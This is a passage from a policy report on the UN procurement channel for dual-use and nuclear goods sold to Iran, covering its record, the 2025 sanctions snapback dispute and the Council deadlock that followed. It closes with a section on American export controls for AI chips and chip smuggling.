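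The dispute was about drones, but the same resolution governed the Secretariat's work on nuclear goods. If Russia was right, UN staff could not have tested the titanium rod even at the Emirates' invitation. They might still have been able to write to a manufacturing country, but a government that disliked the question could have cited Russia's argument as a reason not to answer. The two sides were still exchanging letters in the week before Mythen reported. None of the letters he summarised from the second half of 2022 alleged an unapproved nuclear sale.

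### How much could have gone unseen

Critics of the channel had good reason to think that Iran was buying more than the six cases suggest. The Baden-Württemberg service named four countries on the smuggling routes, but only one of them, the Emirates, appears in the Secretary-General's reports as having seized nuclear-related goods. Some such goods probably went through the other three countries, which either caught nothing or reported nothing. In the Heathrow case, Britain seized industrial seals bound for Iran, and the Secretariat did not learn of it until journalists did. Britain may have seen no need to report the seals, but the UN could not know how many other seizures it had missed.

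Someone in Iran was trying to obtain tungsten segments, capacitors and high-grade metals through foreign traders when the country could legally apply to import listed goods. If those goods fell just short of the thresholds for listing, a careful buyer might have chosen them for that reason.

In 2022 the IAEA reported that Iran was using or installing more of its advanced centrifuges, the IR-2m and IR-6, whose rotors use carbon fibre. Iran may have made the fibre itself, drawn on stocks from before 2016, or bought it abroad undetected. The UN's published reports on trade do not show which of these happened.

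Defenders of the deal could reply that its opponents had looked hard for violations and found few. After leaving the deal in May 2018, the United States had a strong reason to publicise any secret nuclear purchase, and it had large intelligence services to help find one. Its new accusation in October 2019 concerned a missile ingredient shipped more than two years earlier. In December 2019 the United Nations told the Council that it had received no new reports of unapproved nuclear sales, and the Secretary-General's report of June 2020 contained none. Washington may have withheld some findings to protect its sources, but it had shared others.

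IAEA inspections also give the defenders some support. By June 2019 the agency had reported 15 times that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments, and it had visited every site it needed to see under its expanded inspection rules. A large secret purchase of centrifuge parts would have been of limited use unless Iran could also hide the workshop and the plant. But inspectors looked mainly for nuclear material and activities, so they could easily have missed a spectrometer in a university or a few tonnes of metal in a warehouse. The IAEA was also still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

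If the authorities were unlikely to catch and report illegal shipments, the absence of reports is almost no evidence of compliance. Suppose Iran's suppliers sent 20 illegal shipments and the authorities had a one-in-twenty chance of catching and reporting each one, independently of the others. The chance that the UN would hear of none would be about 36%. If the authorities had a one-in-two chance with each shipment, that figure would fall to about one in a million, and the absence of reports would be strong evidence of compliance.

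Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a purchase outside the channel would be detected, and it must have varied a great deal. A German manufacturer's direct sale of a five-axis milling machine was much more likely to attract attention than a box of capacitors resold by a trader in a free port. The lack of proven cases is therefore fairly good evidence against large, repeated sales of conspicuous equipment from countries with strong export controls. It is little evidence either way about small components, goods near the thresholds, or trade through countries that rarely inspected cargo.

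The evidence supports the charge that Iranian buyers continued to use indirect routes, and suspicion of some nuclear-related purchases. It does not establish that Iran received a listed nuclear item without approval. The case of the 50 tonnes of aluminium comes closest to doing so, because the re-exporting country acknowledged sending aluminium to Iran and nobody published a test of it.

Lincy and Mostatabi proposed a way to deal with illicit goods that had already reached Iran. Iran would have to give the IAEA access to any that had gone to its nuclear sector. For goods that had gone to other industries, the exporting country would ask for an end-use certificate, check the goods on site, and possibly demand their return until the Council approved the sale. The buyer would finally have had to answer questions, but the plan would have worked only if Iran had agreed to let foreign officials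 into a factory to inspect a purchase it had never declared.

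## After the United States left: the channel from May 2018 to September 2025

The United States left the nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, and the Procurement Working Group continued without it from the next day. China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and Iran kept their votes, and the EU kept the chair. The United States could no longer stop a sale by objecting in Vienna and, as the Washington Institute pointed out that autumn, would have to rely on another member to object. But it was still a permanent member of the Security Council, and the UN Secretariat still sent it every proposal.

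### Approved in New York, punishable in Washington

On 5 November 2018 the United States reimposed the sanctions it had lifted under the deal, many of which apply to foreign companies. The United States can cut a German firm off from American banks and customers for selling to a sanctioned Iranian buyer, even if the sale broke no German law.

The Washington Institute expected these sanctions to cover much of the channel's trade. Sales to the nuclear programme became risky because the United States was putting Iran's atomic energy organisation back on its sanctions lists. Civilian sales to importers in energy, shipping, shipbuilding or car-making also became risky. Car companies were the channel's largest known group of customers.

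The milling machine for Tabriz could still have gone through every stage in Vienna and New York, and the German exporter would still have had a letter of approval to show to customs. But the letter would not have protected the exporter from the US Treasury. The channel's secrecy rules hid the seller from the public, but the United States, the government most likely to punish the sale, would have learned from the application who was selling what to whom. Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Procurement Faces U.S. Maximum Pressure* suggested that this might deter firms from selling and governments from applying.

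In May 2019 the United States extended its threat of sanctions to work that the deal itself called for. According to the UN Security Council (2019), the United States warned that anyone who took Iran's enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium risked sanctions, as did anyone who helped to expand the Bushehr power station beyond its existing reactor. Work on the existing reactor, and at Fordow and Arak, could continue for a renewable period of 90 days, but the United States reserved the right to cancel this permission at any time. Reactor parts may take a year to make, so anyone ordering them could not be sure that the work would still be permitted when they were ready.

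Five days after that announcement, Iran said it would stop observing the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. Later that month, its ambassador complained to the Secretary-General that American sanctions now extended to the procurement channel's work.

Russia also protested, saying it was unprecedented to openly threaten exporters who were acting in line with a Security Council decision. Punishing approved sales is hard to reconcile with Resolution 2231, which called on all states to support the deal and refrain from undermining it, even if the United States could have replied that the Council's approval only lifted a UN ban and did not oblige any country to keep doing business with the seller.

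The protest came with a draft plan for the working group, set out in the Russian Mission to the UN's *Carta de fecha 11 de junio de 2019* (2019). Under the plan, members would ignore American opinions on proposals, report any American pressure to the Joint Commission, and act together to secure the Council's approval if the United States tried to obstruct it. The last provision added little, because the other four permanent members could already veto any attempt to vote a recommendation down.

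The more useful part of the plan was that members would help exporters benefit from national laws that counter the effect of American sanctions abroad, such as the EU's blocking statute, which forbids European firms to comply with some of those sanctions. Even if such a law protects a firm in a European court, an American bank can still drop the firm as a customer.

The Joint Commission adopted the milder parts of this language. In its December 2019 report, it promised to "use all available means" to keep the channel stable, a phrase also used in the Russian draft. Russia wanted the Commission to condemn the United States, but the Commission only noted the sanctions "with regret" and announced no specific protection for exporters.

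### The last 15 proposals

Governments had sent 37 proposals by June 2018 and sent 15 more over the next three years. The table tracks each of the 15 to its final outcome. The figures come from the Joint Commission, the UN Security Council, the UN Security Council's *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2019), the UN Security Council (2020) and Byrne Nason. The row for the first half of 2020 is the difference between the totals before and after that period.

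| Period | Proposals | Approved | Not approved | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to November 2018 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2018 to June 2019 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| June to December 2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2019 to June 2020 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| June to December 2020 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| December 2020 to June 2021 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 1 | 1 |

The total number of proposals therefore stood at 44 in December 2019 and 52 in June 2021. Of the 52, the Council approved 37 (71%) and did not approve five, and governments withdrew the other ten. Governments had sent about 15 proposals a year until June 2018, then sent five a year until mid-2021 and none after that.

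The Council approved 13 of the last 15 proposals, or 87%, compared with 24 of the first 37, or 65%. The United States may have been the strictest reviewer, or it may be that by 2018 only experienced applicants with straightforward sales were still applying. With so few proposals, the difference could also be chance. The remaining members still recommended against two sales after June 2018, one of which had been pending when the period began.

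The drop in proposals fits the return of American sanctions fairly well. Governments sent 13 proposals in the six months to June 2018 and only seven in the following year. But the sanctions do not easily explain why proposals recovered slightly in 2020, when the sanctions were still in force, or why they stopped altogether in 2021, when a new American administration was negotiating a return to the deal.

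The small number of applicants may matter more. No new government joined the original five after June 2018. One state submitted all five proposals in the second half of 2018, and one state submitted all three in the second half of 2020. The Joint Commission named neither, and they may have been the same state. With so few governments involved, a policy change at one licensing office, or one manufacturer's decision to leave the Iranian market, could have ended the flow of proposals.

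In February 2021 Iran stopped implementing the IAEA's expanded inspection rules, and by that spring it was enriching uranium to 60%, far above the deal's limit. This would have given a licensing office good reason to become more cautious, but no government has said publicly that this was why it stopped applying to the channel.

The last proposal, for dual-use goods, arrived after 18 December 2020. The Secretary-General reported on 21 June 2021 that the UN Security Council had approved it. If the review took at least 42 days, as even the quickest early reviews did, the proposal arrived by about 10 May 2021.

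In September 2020 the United States declared that the old UN sanctions were back in force, which in its view meant that the channel no longer existed. Most of the Council's members rejected its right to restore the sanctions. The working group carried on, and that December it still had a proposal under review, which the Council later approved. The new US administration withdrew the declaration in February 2021.

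### Fifty days

A proposal took 50 calendar days on average, or about 36 working days. That is close to the 35 working days allowed in total for a fully extended review and the Council's five days, which suggests that governments usually asked for more time.

The figure could have been much the same if governments did not reply, since a proposal that one of them never answered might have gone through only on day 30. Translation and public holidays would also have added days, and a few disputed proposals sent to the Joint Commission could have raised the average.

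The UN's average processing times are too inconsistent to show whether the group worked faster after the United States left. The average fell from nearly 51 days in June 2018 to 48 a year later, which implies that the nine proposals completed in between took only about 37 days each, roughly the length of a review without an extension. But by December 2019 the average was back at 50, after only one more proposal had been completed. That proposal would have had to take more than 80 days, while the longest route in the rules took about 70. The UN may have changed its method of calculation, so the earlier fall could be an artefact too.

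### The control lists stayed out of date

In November 2019 one Council member blocked a routine update of the control lists. The IAEA had published new editions of the Part 1 and Part 2 lists, and on 15 November the Facilitator, Belgium's ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that the Council adopt them. A week later the member put the proposal on hold until it had consulted him and the Secretariat further. The UN Security Council's account does not identify the member or its objection.

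The Council seems never to have made the update. Its *Fourteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2022) and *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024) both still refer to the older editions.

As a result, exporters and officials had two sets of lists to check. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopt new editions into their own law, so a German firm could have needed a national licence, but usually not the Council's approval, for a product that only the newer list covered. If the group had relaxed an entry, the firm could have needed the Council's approval but not a national licence, because the Council's older list would still apply. How much this mattered depended on what had changed between editions, and after mid-2021 there were no proposals for it to affect.

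Council members also disagreed over whether the lack of a formal objection amounted to approval. In August 2019 Russia proposed to export equipment to Iran under the separate rules for missile-related goods. Three members asked the Council to refuse, and the Facilitator recorded the proposal as not approved. Russia insisted that nobody had formally objected by the deadline and that the Council had therefore approved the sale. Nearly two years later Russia was still asking for a correction. Byrne Nason, by then the Facilitator, drafted a reply declining to issue one, and a Council member objected to the draft.

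### Reactor equipment kept moving

Notifications continued after proposals stopped. Governments notified the Council of seven transfers of equipment and technology for light-water reactors in the half-year to June 2021, according to Byrne Nason. They sent five in the first half of 2022, according to the UN Security Council (2022), and eight in the second half. The UN Security Council's *Seventeenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024) gives 14 for the half-year to June 2024, and another four followed by December. The figures from 2022 onward add up to at least 31 notifications after the last proposal, not counting the periods in between.

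The reports do not name the suppliers or the reactor. Russia built Bushehr and supplies its fuel, so it probably sent most of the notifications. A Russian state company has less to lose from American sanctions than a German toolmaker with American customers. The American permission of May 2019 also covered the existing reactor at first. The trade therefore shows only that sanctions did not stop a state-backed supplier with a long-term project, and ordinary exporters were much more exposed to them.

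The other exempt projects fared worse. Governments sent three notifications about the conversion of Fordow in the first half of 2019, but the later reports cited here record none. The United States ended its permission for work there in December 2019. By late 2022 Iran was using the plant to enrich uranium to 60%, so little remained of the plan to make stable isotopes there instead. The cited reports, from June 2019 onwards, record no notifications about the Arak reactor.

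### Ready, with nothing to review

The participants maintained throughout that the channel was working. The working group postponed one meeting during the pandemic, but the Joint Commission still described the channel as "fully operational". In June 2021 the Facilitator's report said that the Commission "continues to review proposals". A year later the wording had changed to "continues to stand ready to review proposals".

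There was some substance to this. The group had processed 15 new proposals without the United States and had both approved and refused sales. It continued to meet and offered to explain the procedure to other governments, and its coordinator maintained the technical tools for receiving applications. Keeping the channel open took few resources, and if the talks of 2021 and 2022 had brought the United States back into the deal, exporters could have applied at once instead of waiting months for diplomats to set up a new system.

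In June 2021 the Secretary-General told the UN Security Council that the channel was a "vital transparency and confidence-building mechanism" that provided assurances about transfers to Iran. But it could provide assurances only about the transfers that governments submitted, and they had submitted one in the previous six months. In late 2018 the Washington Institute had criticized the UN for relying on weak self-reporting, and this criticism became stronger once governments stopped submitting proposals.

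Meanwhile Iran was building centrifuges on a large scale. In November 2024 the IAEA verified that Iran had finished installing 18 more cascades (linked chains) of IR-2m centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant, according to the UN Security Council. Iran had no reason to ask for permission to import materials for these machines, since they went beyond what the deal allowed and any reviewer could have refused. The IAEA also lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows (flexible joints in the rotor) Iran was making after Iran stopped the extra monitoring in 2021.

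The claim of readiness also became harder to accept as the surrounding institutions weakened. The Joint Commission did not meet between mid-December 2023 and mid-December 2024. The Facilitator sent and received 76 official communications in the second half of 2019, but only 11 in the second half of 2024. Part of that fall was due to the UN's restrictions on arms and missiles, which had expired by then. But a government that applied in 2024 would have used control lists at least five years out of date and needed a decision from a group that had not reviewed a sale since 2021.

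The critics were therefore right that the channel provided almost no information about dual-use goods in these years. Calling it an empty procedure goes slightly too far, because the legal requirement remained, however little the channel was used. A firm that shipped a listed machine tool to Tabriz in 2023 without the Council's approval was breaking a binding resolution.

The working group had held 99 meetings by late May 2025. Fifty of them had taken place since early December 2019, and governments sent it eight proposals in that period. The Joint Commission had no proposals left to review, but it reported that the channel "remained ready to receive and consider proposals". The Council had no Facilitator, so Greece's ambassador, who held the Council's presidency that month, forwarded the report.

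## The return of UN sanctions and the end of the channel, September 2025 to December 2026

The Procurement Working Group had nothing to review when France, Germany and the United Kingdom wrote to the Security Council on 28 August 2025. They declared Iran in "significant non-performance" of the nuclear deal, which started the 30-day countdown known as snapback. By their account, the UN's ban on most dual-use sales to Iran returned at the end of September and the channel closed. Russia, China and Iran say that the letter had no legal effect and that the channel expired on 18 October.

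### Why a veto could not stop snapback

Imposing UN sanctions normally takes a resolution, which any of the five permanent members can veto. Russia or China would probably have vetoed new sanctions on Iran, so the 2015 negotiators arranged for the old ones to return without a new resolution. Once a state in the deal had complained, the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, as UN News (2025) explained. If no member proposed a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.

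Russia could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning in such a vote, because defeating the draft brought them back. France, Britain and the United States could each have vetoed continued relief, even if the other 14 members had wanted it.

The sanctions were due to return at midnight GMT on 28 September (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of ‘Snapping Back’*). That was still the evening of 27 September in New York, so accounts give both dates. The Europeans' right to use snapback was due to lapse with the rest of the resolution on 18 October, so a complaint made after mid-September would have been too late to restore the sanctions.

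### August and September 2025

According to Crowell & Moring's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran*, the three governments were open to a limited extension if Iran resumed negotiations with the United States, cooperated with inspectors and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. These terms were hard for Iran to accept because the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reported that talks on an extension failed before the August letter.

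South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September, according to the monitoring group Security Council Report (2025). The next day, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. When the Council voted on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continued sanctions relief, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

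A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, to 18 April 2026. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that the proposal failed by the same result, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. France complained that Iran would not disclose the location of 450 kg of enriched uranium. Slovenia and Sierra Leone objected that the draft included no definite steps for Iran to take in return for the extra time. After the vote, Russia's representative told the Council that there had been no snapback and would be none.

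### Two readings of Resolution 2231

Britain argued that snapback required only that a state in the deal give notice that it believed another party was in significant non-performance. The resolution's wording supports this. There is also little doubt that Iran had gone beyond the deal's limits. According to the UN Security Council, the IAEA reported in November 2025 that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the permitted amount.

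Iran replied that the three governments had broken their own commitments first and so had no standing to complain. China blamed the American withdrawal of 2018, which it said had deprived Iran of the deal's economic benefits and left it no choice but to cut back its compliance. This is a serious argument about fairness, and the deal did allow a party to stop performing its commitments if another party's breach went unresolved. But Resolution 2231 does not require a state to have kept its own commitments before it can use snapback.

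The other objection was that a complaint had to go through the deal's own dispute procedure before it reached the Council. Russia made this argument in a letter of 11 August, published by the United Nations (2025). The Europeans answered that they had started the procedure in January 2020 and that the EU, as coordinator, had confirmed it the same day. Russia said the Joint Commission had never decided to activate the procedure, and Iran said the participants had never exhausted it.

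The European case is stronger than Russia's on the text. The Joint Commission generally worked by consensus, so if it had to agree before a dispute could begin, Iran could have blocked any complaint against itself. That is hard to reconcile with a mechanism designed so that a veto could not stop it. Russia's point has some basis, since the deal expected a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. The European case would have been stronger if the three governments had pursued the dispute to a formal end after 2020.

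Whether Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October also depends on whether the August letter was valid. Russia, China and Iran rely on paragraph 8, which set that date for all the resolution's provisions to end. Under paragraph 12, however, a completed snapback cancels paragraph 8, so if the letter was valid, the expiry date no longer applied.

The UN Secretariat sided with the Europeans. It notified member states that the old resolutions applied again and restored the 1737 Committee's website and sanctions list. Iran and Russia objected, and the Secretariat cannot settle the legal dispute. But the Europeans had a much stronger case than the United States did in its failed 2020 attempt to restore the sanctions, because they had never left the deal.

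### Selling a machine to Tabriz now

The German toolmaker has no channel under either reading. If snapback was valid, it cancelled the paragraphs of Resolution 2231 that created the channel, and if it was void, those paragraphs expired three weeks later. The two sides disagree about what replaced the channel.

If the sanctions are back, selling a five-axis milling machine to an Iranian car plant is banned. Resolution 1803 of 2008 forbids sales to Iran of goods on the Part 2 list, except for use in light-water reactors and IAEA technical projects. If Resolution 2231 expired, no UN rule forbids the sale, and the exporter's government decides under its own law.

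| Sale to Iran | If the old sanctions are back | If Resolution 2231 expired |
|---|---|---|
| Listed milling machine for a car plant | Banned | National export rules only |
| Listed pump used only in a light-water reactor | Allowed on conditions, with notice to the 1737 Committee | National export rules only |
| Unlisted machine | Banned if the exporting state judges that it would aid enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work or missiles | National export rules only |

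Resolution 1737 lets its committee approve some sales case by case, if the goods would clearly not help Iran's sensitive nuclear work or its missiles. But that power covers the bans in Resolution 1737 itself, and the broader 2008 ban does not repeat it. A government that wanted to sell the machine could ask the committee for approval, but its legal case would be weak.

A contract signed before the sanctions returned would not help much either. Resolution 2231 protects such contracts only if carrying them out is also consistent with the earlier resolutions, so it would not cover the delivery of a banned machine.

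The dispute in New York hardly matters to the German firm, which must obey EU law whatever Russia thinks of snapback. The Council of the European Union confirmed on 29 September 2025 that sanctions were back in force (Strachota, *Iran*, Centre for Eastern Studies, Warsaw, 2025). The EU and Britain also brought back measures that went further than the UN's (Baker McKenzie, *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3*). The firm still faces the American sanctions that have discouraged such sales since 2018.

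China's government does not recognise the ban, so its licensing office could let a Chinese toolmaker sell the same machine without, in its own view, breaking any UN rule. It might still refuse, because China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has its own export controls. Before snapback, China and the governments that now recognise the ban agreed that a binding resolution prohibited selling the machine without the Council's approval, but they no longer share such a rule.

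The shipment would also carry risks that the Chinese government could not remove. Resolution 1929 of 2010 authorises states to seize banned cargo, so a country that accepts the European reading could impound a machine that left Shanghai legally. A bank or insurer might refuse the business for the same reason. By June 2026 the United States was also blockading Iranian ports, during the war that had begun in February.

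Suppliers to the Bushehr power station face the smallest change, because the old resolutions also exempt light-water reactors. Governments sent the Council six notifications of exempt nuclear transfers in the second half of 2025, most of them probably from Russia. The restored rules require notice to a committee, which is awkward for Russia because it says the committee does not exist.

### The working group and its files

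Governments sent no proposals in the channel's last months, so the total stayed at 52. The Secretariat was still in contact with the working group during the second half of 2025, according to the Secretary-General's December report. He gave no date for a last meeting and did not mention a formal closure. At the end of May, the UN Security Council had appointed Slovenia's ambassador to the vacant post of Facilitator, and the mandate ended on 18 October.

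That December the Council argued over whether the EU could still brief it as the deal's coordinator. Russia's ambassador said it could not, because the Joint Commission no longer existed, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025). Iran said the Secretary-General had no mandate to report on the resolution either. Other members evidently disagreed, since the Council was due to receive his next report in June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

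In May 2025, the Council's website still had the September 2017 versions of the working group's procedures and forms, according to the United Nations (2025). The proposals remain confidential because the end of the channel did not change the UN's classification rules. The Secretary-General's December report included no plan for the files.

Those files would now be useful to investigators because they identify the buyers and declared locations for 37 approved sales. An inspector could start by asking whether the machines were still there. It is unclear whether Iran would have the right to refuse access. Its companies and ministry had promised the exporting states access in the end-use certificates, and a government could argue that these promises still apply after the channel's end. Iran might well disagree, since it considers itself free of the deal's nuclear restrictions, according to Iran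 Daily's *Iran announces JCPOA termination; blasts UN resolutions revival* (2025). Iran International's *Iran, Russia, China question IAEA’s mandate after end of UN resolution* (2025) reports that the three countries also told the IAEA in October 2025 that its monitoring under the deal should end.

### A committee without a chair

Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions under snapback, but running the restored sanctions took many further decisions under the ordinary rules, and the two governments could block almost all of them. Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington group that favours pressure on Iran, had expected this difficulty. He told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments recreated the Panel of Experts, the group of investigators disbanded in 2016.

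The UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, proposed eight experts, but the 1737 Committee decides by consensus and did not approve them. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the reason was apparently Russian and Chinese opposition. An American proposal to update the sanctions list also failed for lack of consensus. The committee had held no meetings by June 2026.

The committee did handle some routine requests. Governments sent it 13 requests to exempt payments or property from the asset freeze, and it objected to none. Each time, China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee, but they evidently did not block the request. They were apparently willing to allow individual exceptions while refusing anything that would help to enforce the sanctions.

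The dispute also affected committees unrelated to Iran. The Council allocates the chairs of all its subsidiary bodies together each year, and it could not agree on the list for 2026 because Russia and China would not accept an Iran committee on it. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). Each month, the country holding the Council's presidency looked after the Iran committee.

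Russia and China had less success in keeping Iran off the Council's agenda, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In March and June 2026 they forced votes on whether to hold a meeting about the committee, and lost both 11 to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. But they had already blocked the reports that the meetings were supposed to discuss, so members only restated their positions.

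In June, Liberia suggested getting round this by having the Council ask the Secretary-General for temporary reporting by his own staff, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. This would have met Russia's 2022 objection that the Secretariat could not investigate without a mandate from the Council, but Russia could have vetoed the mandate.

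### The referral and the veto of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

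The referral gave the Council a reason to discuss Iran that did not depend on Resolution 2231. The IAEA's statute provides for such reports, so even a government that thought the Council's earlier consideration of Iran had ended in October 2025 would have had difficulty arguing that this new matter had ended too. But the referral imposed no sanctions, and any new ones would have needed a resolution, which a permanent member could veto.

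Nobody had been appointed to the Panel, and its mandate was due to end on 26 September. The committee has no fixed term, as The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes, but the Panel's mandate needed renewal. On 17 September the United States proposed extending it for another year. Russia and China vetoed the draft, eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

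Russia said the resolution had no legal basis because snapback had been illegal. The United States accused the two governments of suppressing reports that would implicate them. Both motives could have played a part. Russia's legal position had been consistent since 2025, but in 2024 it had also vetoed the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea, which nobody disputed were in force.

The immediate loss was small because the Panel had never started work. But the sanctions, like the channel before them, now have no UN investigators. If the Emirates seized another titanium rod bound for Iran, a stricter rule would apply than in 2017, but the UN would still have no standing team to test it.

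The United States said it would stop trying to establish the Panel through the committee and focus instead on getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). By 1 October it was also pressing for a new multinational monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The Associated Press had described one possible model, the team of governments that took over monitoring North Korea after a Russian veto. A version for Iran might include the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

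Such a team could inspect seized goods and publish its findings without Russian or Chinese approval, but it would have more trouble than the old Panel in persuading either government. The Panel included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its agreed findings difficult for those governments to dismiss. A team drawn from Iran's accusers would have to rely entirely on the quality of its evidence. It also could not oblige the Chinese government to answer a letter about a Chinese manufacturer's serial numbers.

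Britain told the UN General Assembly that the sanctions still bound every member state, according to Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). Britain acknowledged that the Council's work on Iran would be harder without the Panel.

### Buying under a new agreement

The United States and Iran negotiated during the ceasefire that began in April 2026 but had reached no agreement by June. In September the Associated Press described the war as a stalemate. Security Council Report says the talks covered Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions, and does not mention any arrangement for purchases of dual-use goods.

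A lasting agreement would have to deal with Iran's nuclear and dual-use imports. If Iran kept any civil nuclear industry, or if its car plants bought listed machine tools again, the parties would have to choose between banning the sales, reviewing each one and trusting national licensing offices. They chose review in 2015, and the Council could do so again. But it would first have to adopt a resolution lifting the old sanctions in terms acceptable both to governments that say the sanctions are still in force and to those that say they ended in 2025.

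## Vetting purchases of AI chips: present practice and what the channel's record implies

No international body approves sales of AI chips, the processors that companies use by the thousand to train and run AI models. Governments license exports separately. The American licensing office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, matters most because American companies design most of these chips. AI chips are dual-use goods, like five-axis milling machines. The same processor can help a hospital read scans or an army plan cyberattacks.

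### What the American rules control

The American control list works much like the Part 2 list. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The main measure, total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. Chips typically do half as many operations when the numbers are twice as long, so the score is about the same at either length.

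PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* gives performance thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. A data-centre chip that reaches 4,800 is on the export control list whatever its size. The lower thresholds apply to chips that also have high performance per square millimetre, which makes it harder to get round the rule by using several smaller chips. American officials added this density test in October 2023. Their first rule, a year earlier, had instead limited how fast a powerful chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia had responded by designing versions for China that exchanged data more slowly.

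Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the chip. The table shows the licence rules for a chip like the H200 under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, and the older rules it left in place. "Chinese company" here means one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The same rules apply to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

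| Buyer | American export licence |
|---|---|
| Any buyer in China or Macau | Required |
| Chinese company's branch in another country | Required |
| Buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Required, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale |
| Data centre anywhere that will supply a large amount of computing to Chinese companies | Required |
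| Other buyers in most allied countries | Usually not required |

The Bureau added the five named countries because it saw a higher than normal risk that chips would pass through them to forbidden buyers. It also threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower standing in the American export control system.

China can buy some chips legally. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. According to the law firm Finnegan, the exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply, that nobody will divert the chips, and that it has checked who its customers are. Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed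 50% of American sales of the same product, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The same chips still face a presumption of denial if they would reach China from a third country, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

The seller makes these promises, whereas in the procurement channel the buyer and an Iranian ministry signed the end-use certificate. A chip exporter can take responsibility for the questions it asked a customer but has little control over the chips once the customer has them.

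The United States has also tried approving buyers instead of individual sales. Under its validated end-user scheme, a data centre operator that passes a review can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide. It also updated the scheme for data centres and gave approved operators until January 2026 to meet basic security obligations, according to Hogan Lovells. The United States never enforced the rule, and the Bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026.

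### Smuggling, and checks after delivery

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American export controls assume someone can find out where chips go after the sale but provide no means of doing so. The channel had a similar weakness, since the exporting state had a right to inspect the goods but no duty to do so.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which was summarizing an NBC report (*美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 16 Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000. At that price $2.5 billion would buy 80,000 chips, though the true number would be lower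 because part of a server's price pays for other components. Even a tenth of the $2.5 billion would be worth far more than any diversion governments reported to the UN in connection with Iran's nuclear purchases.

Lawmakers are examining whether American officials mishandled the Megaspeed case, which concerns Singapore and involves Nvidia, and House Democrats have asked for records of it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

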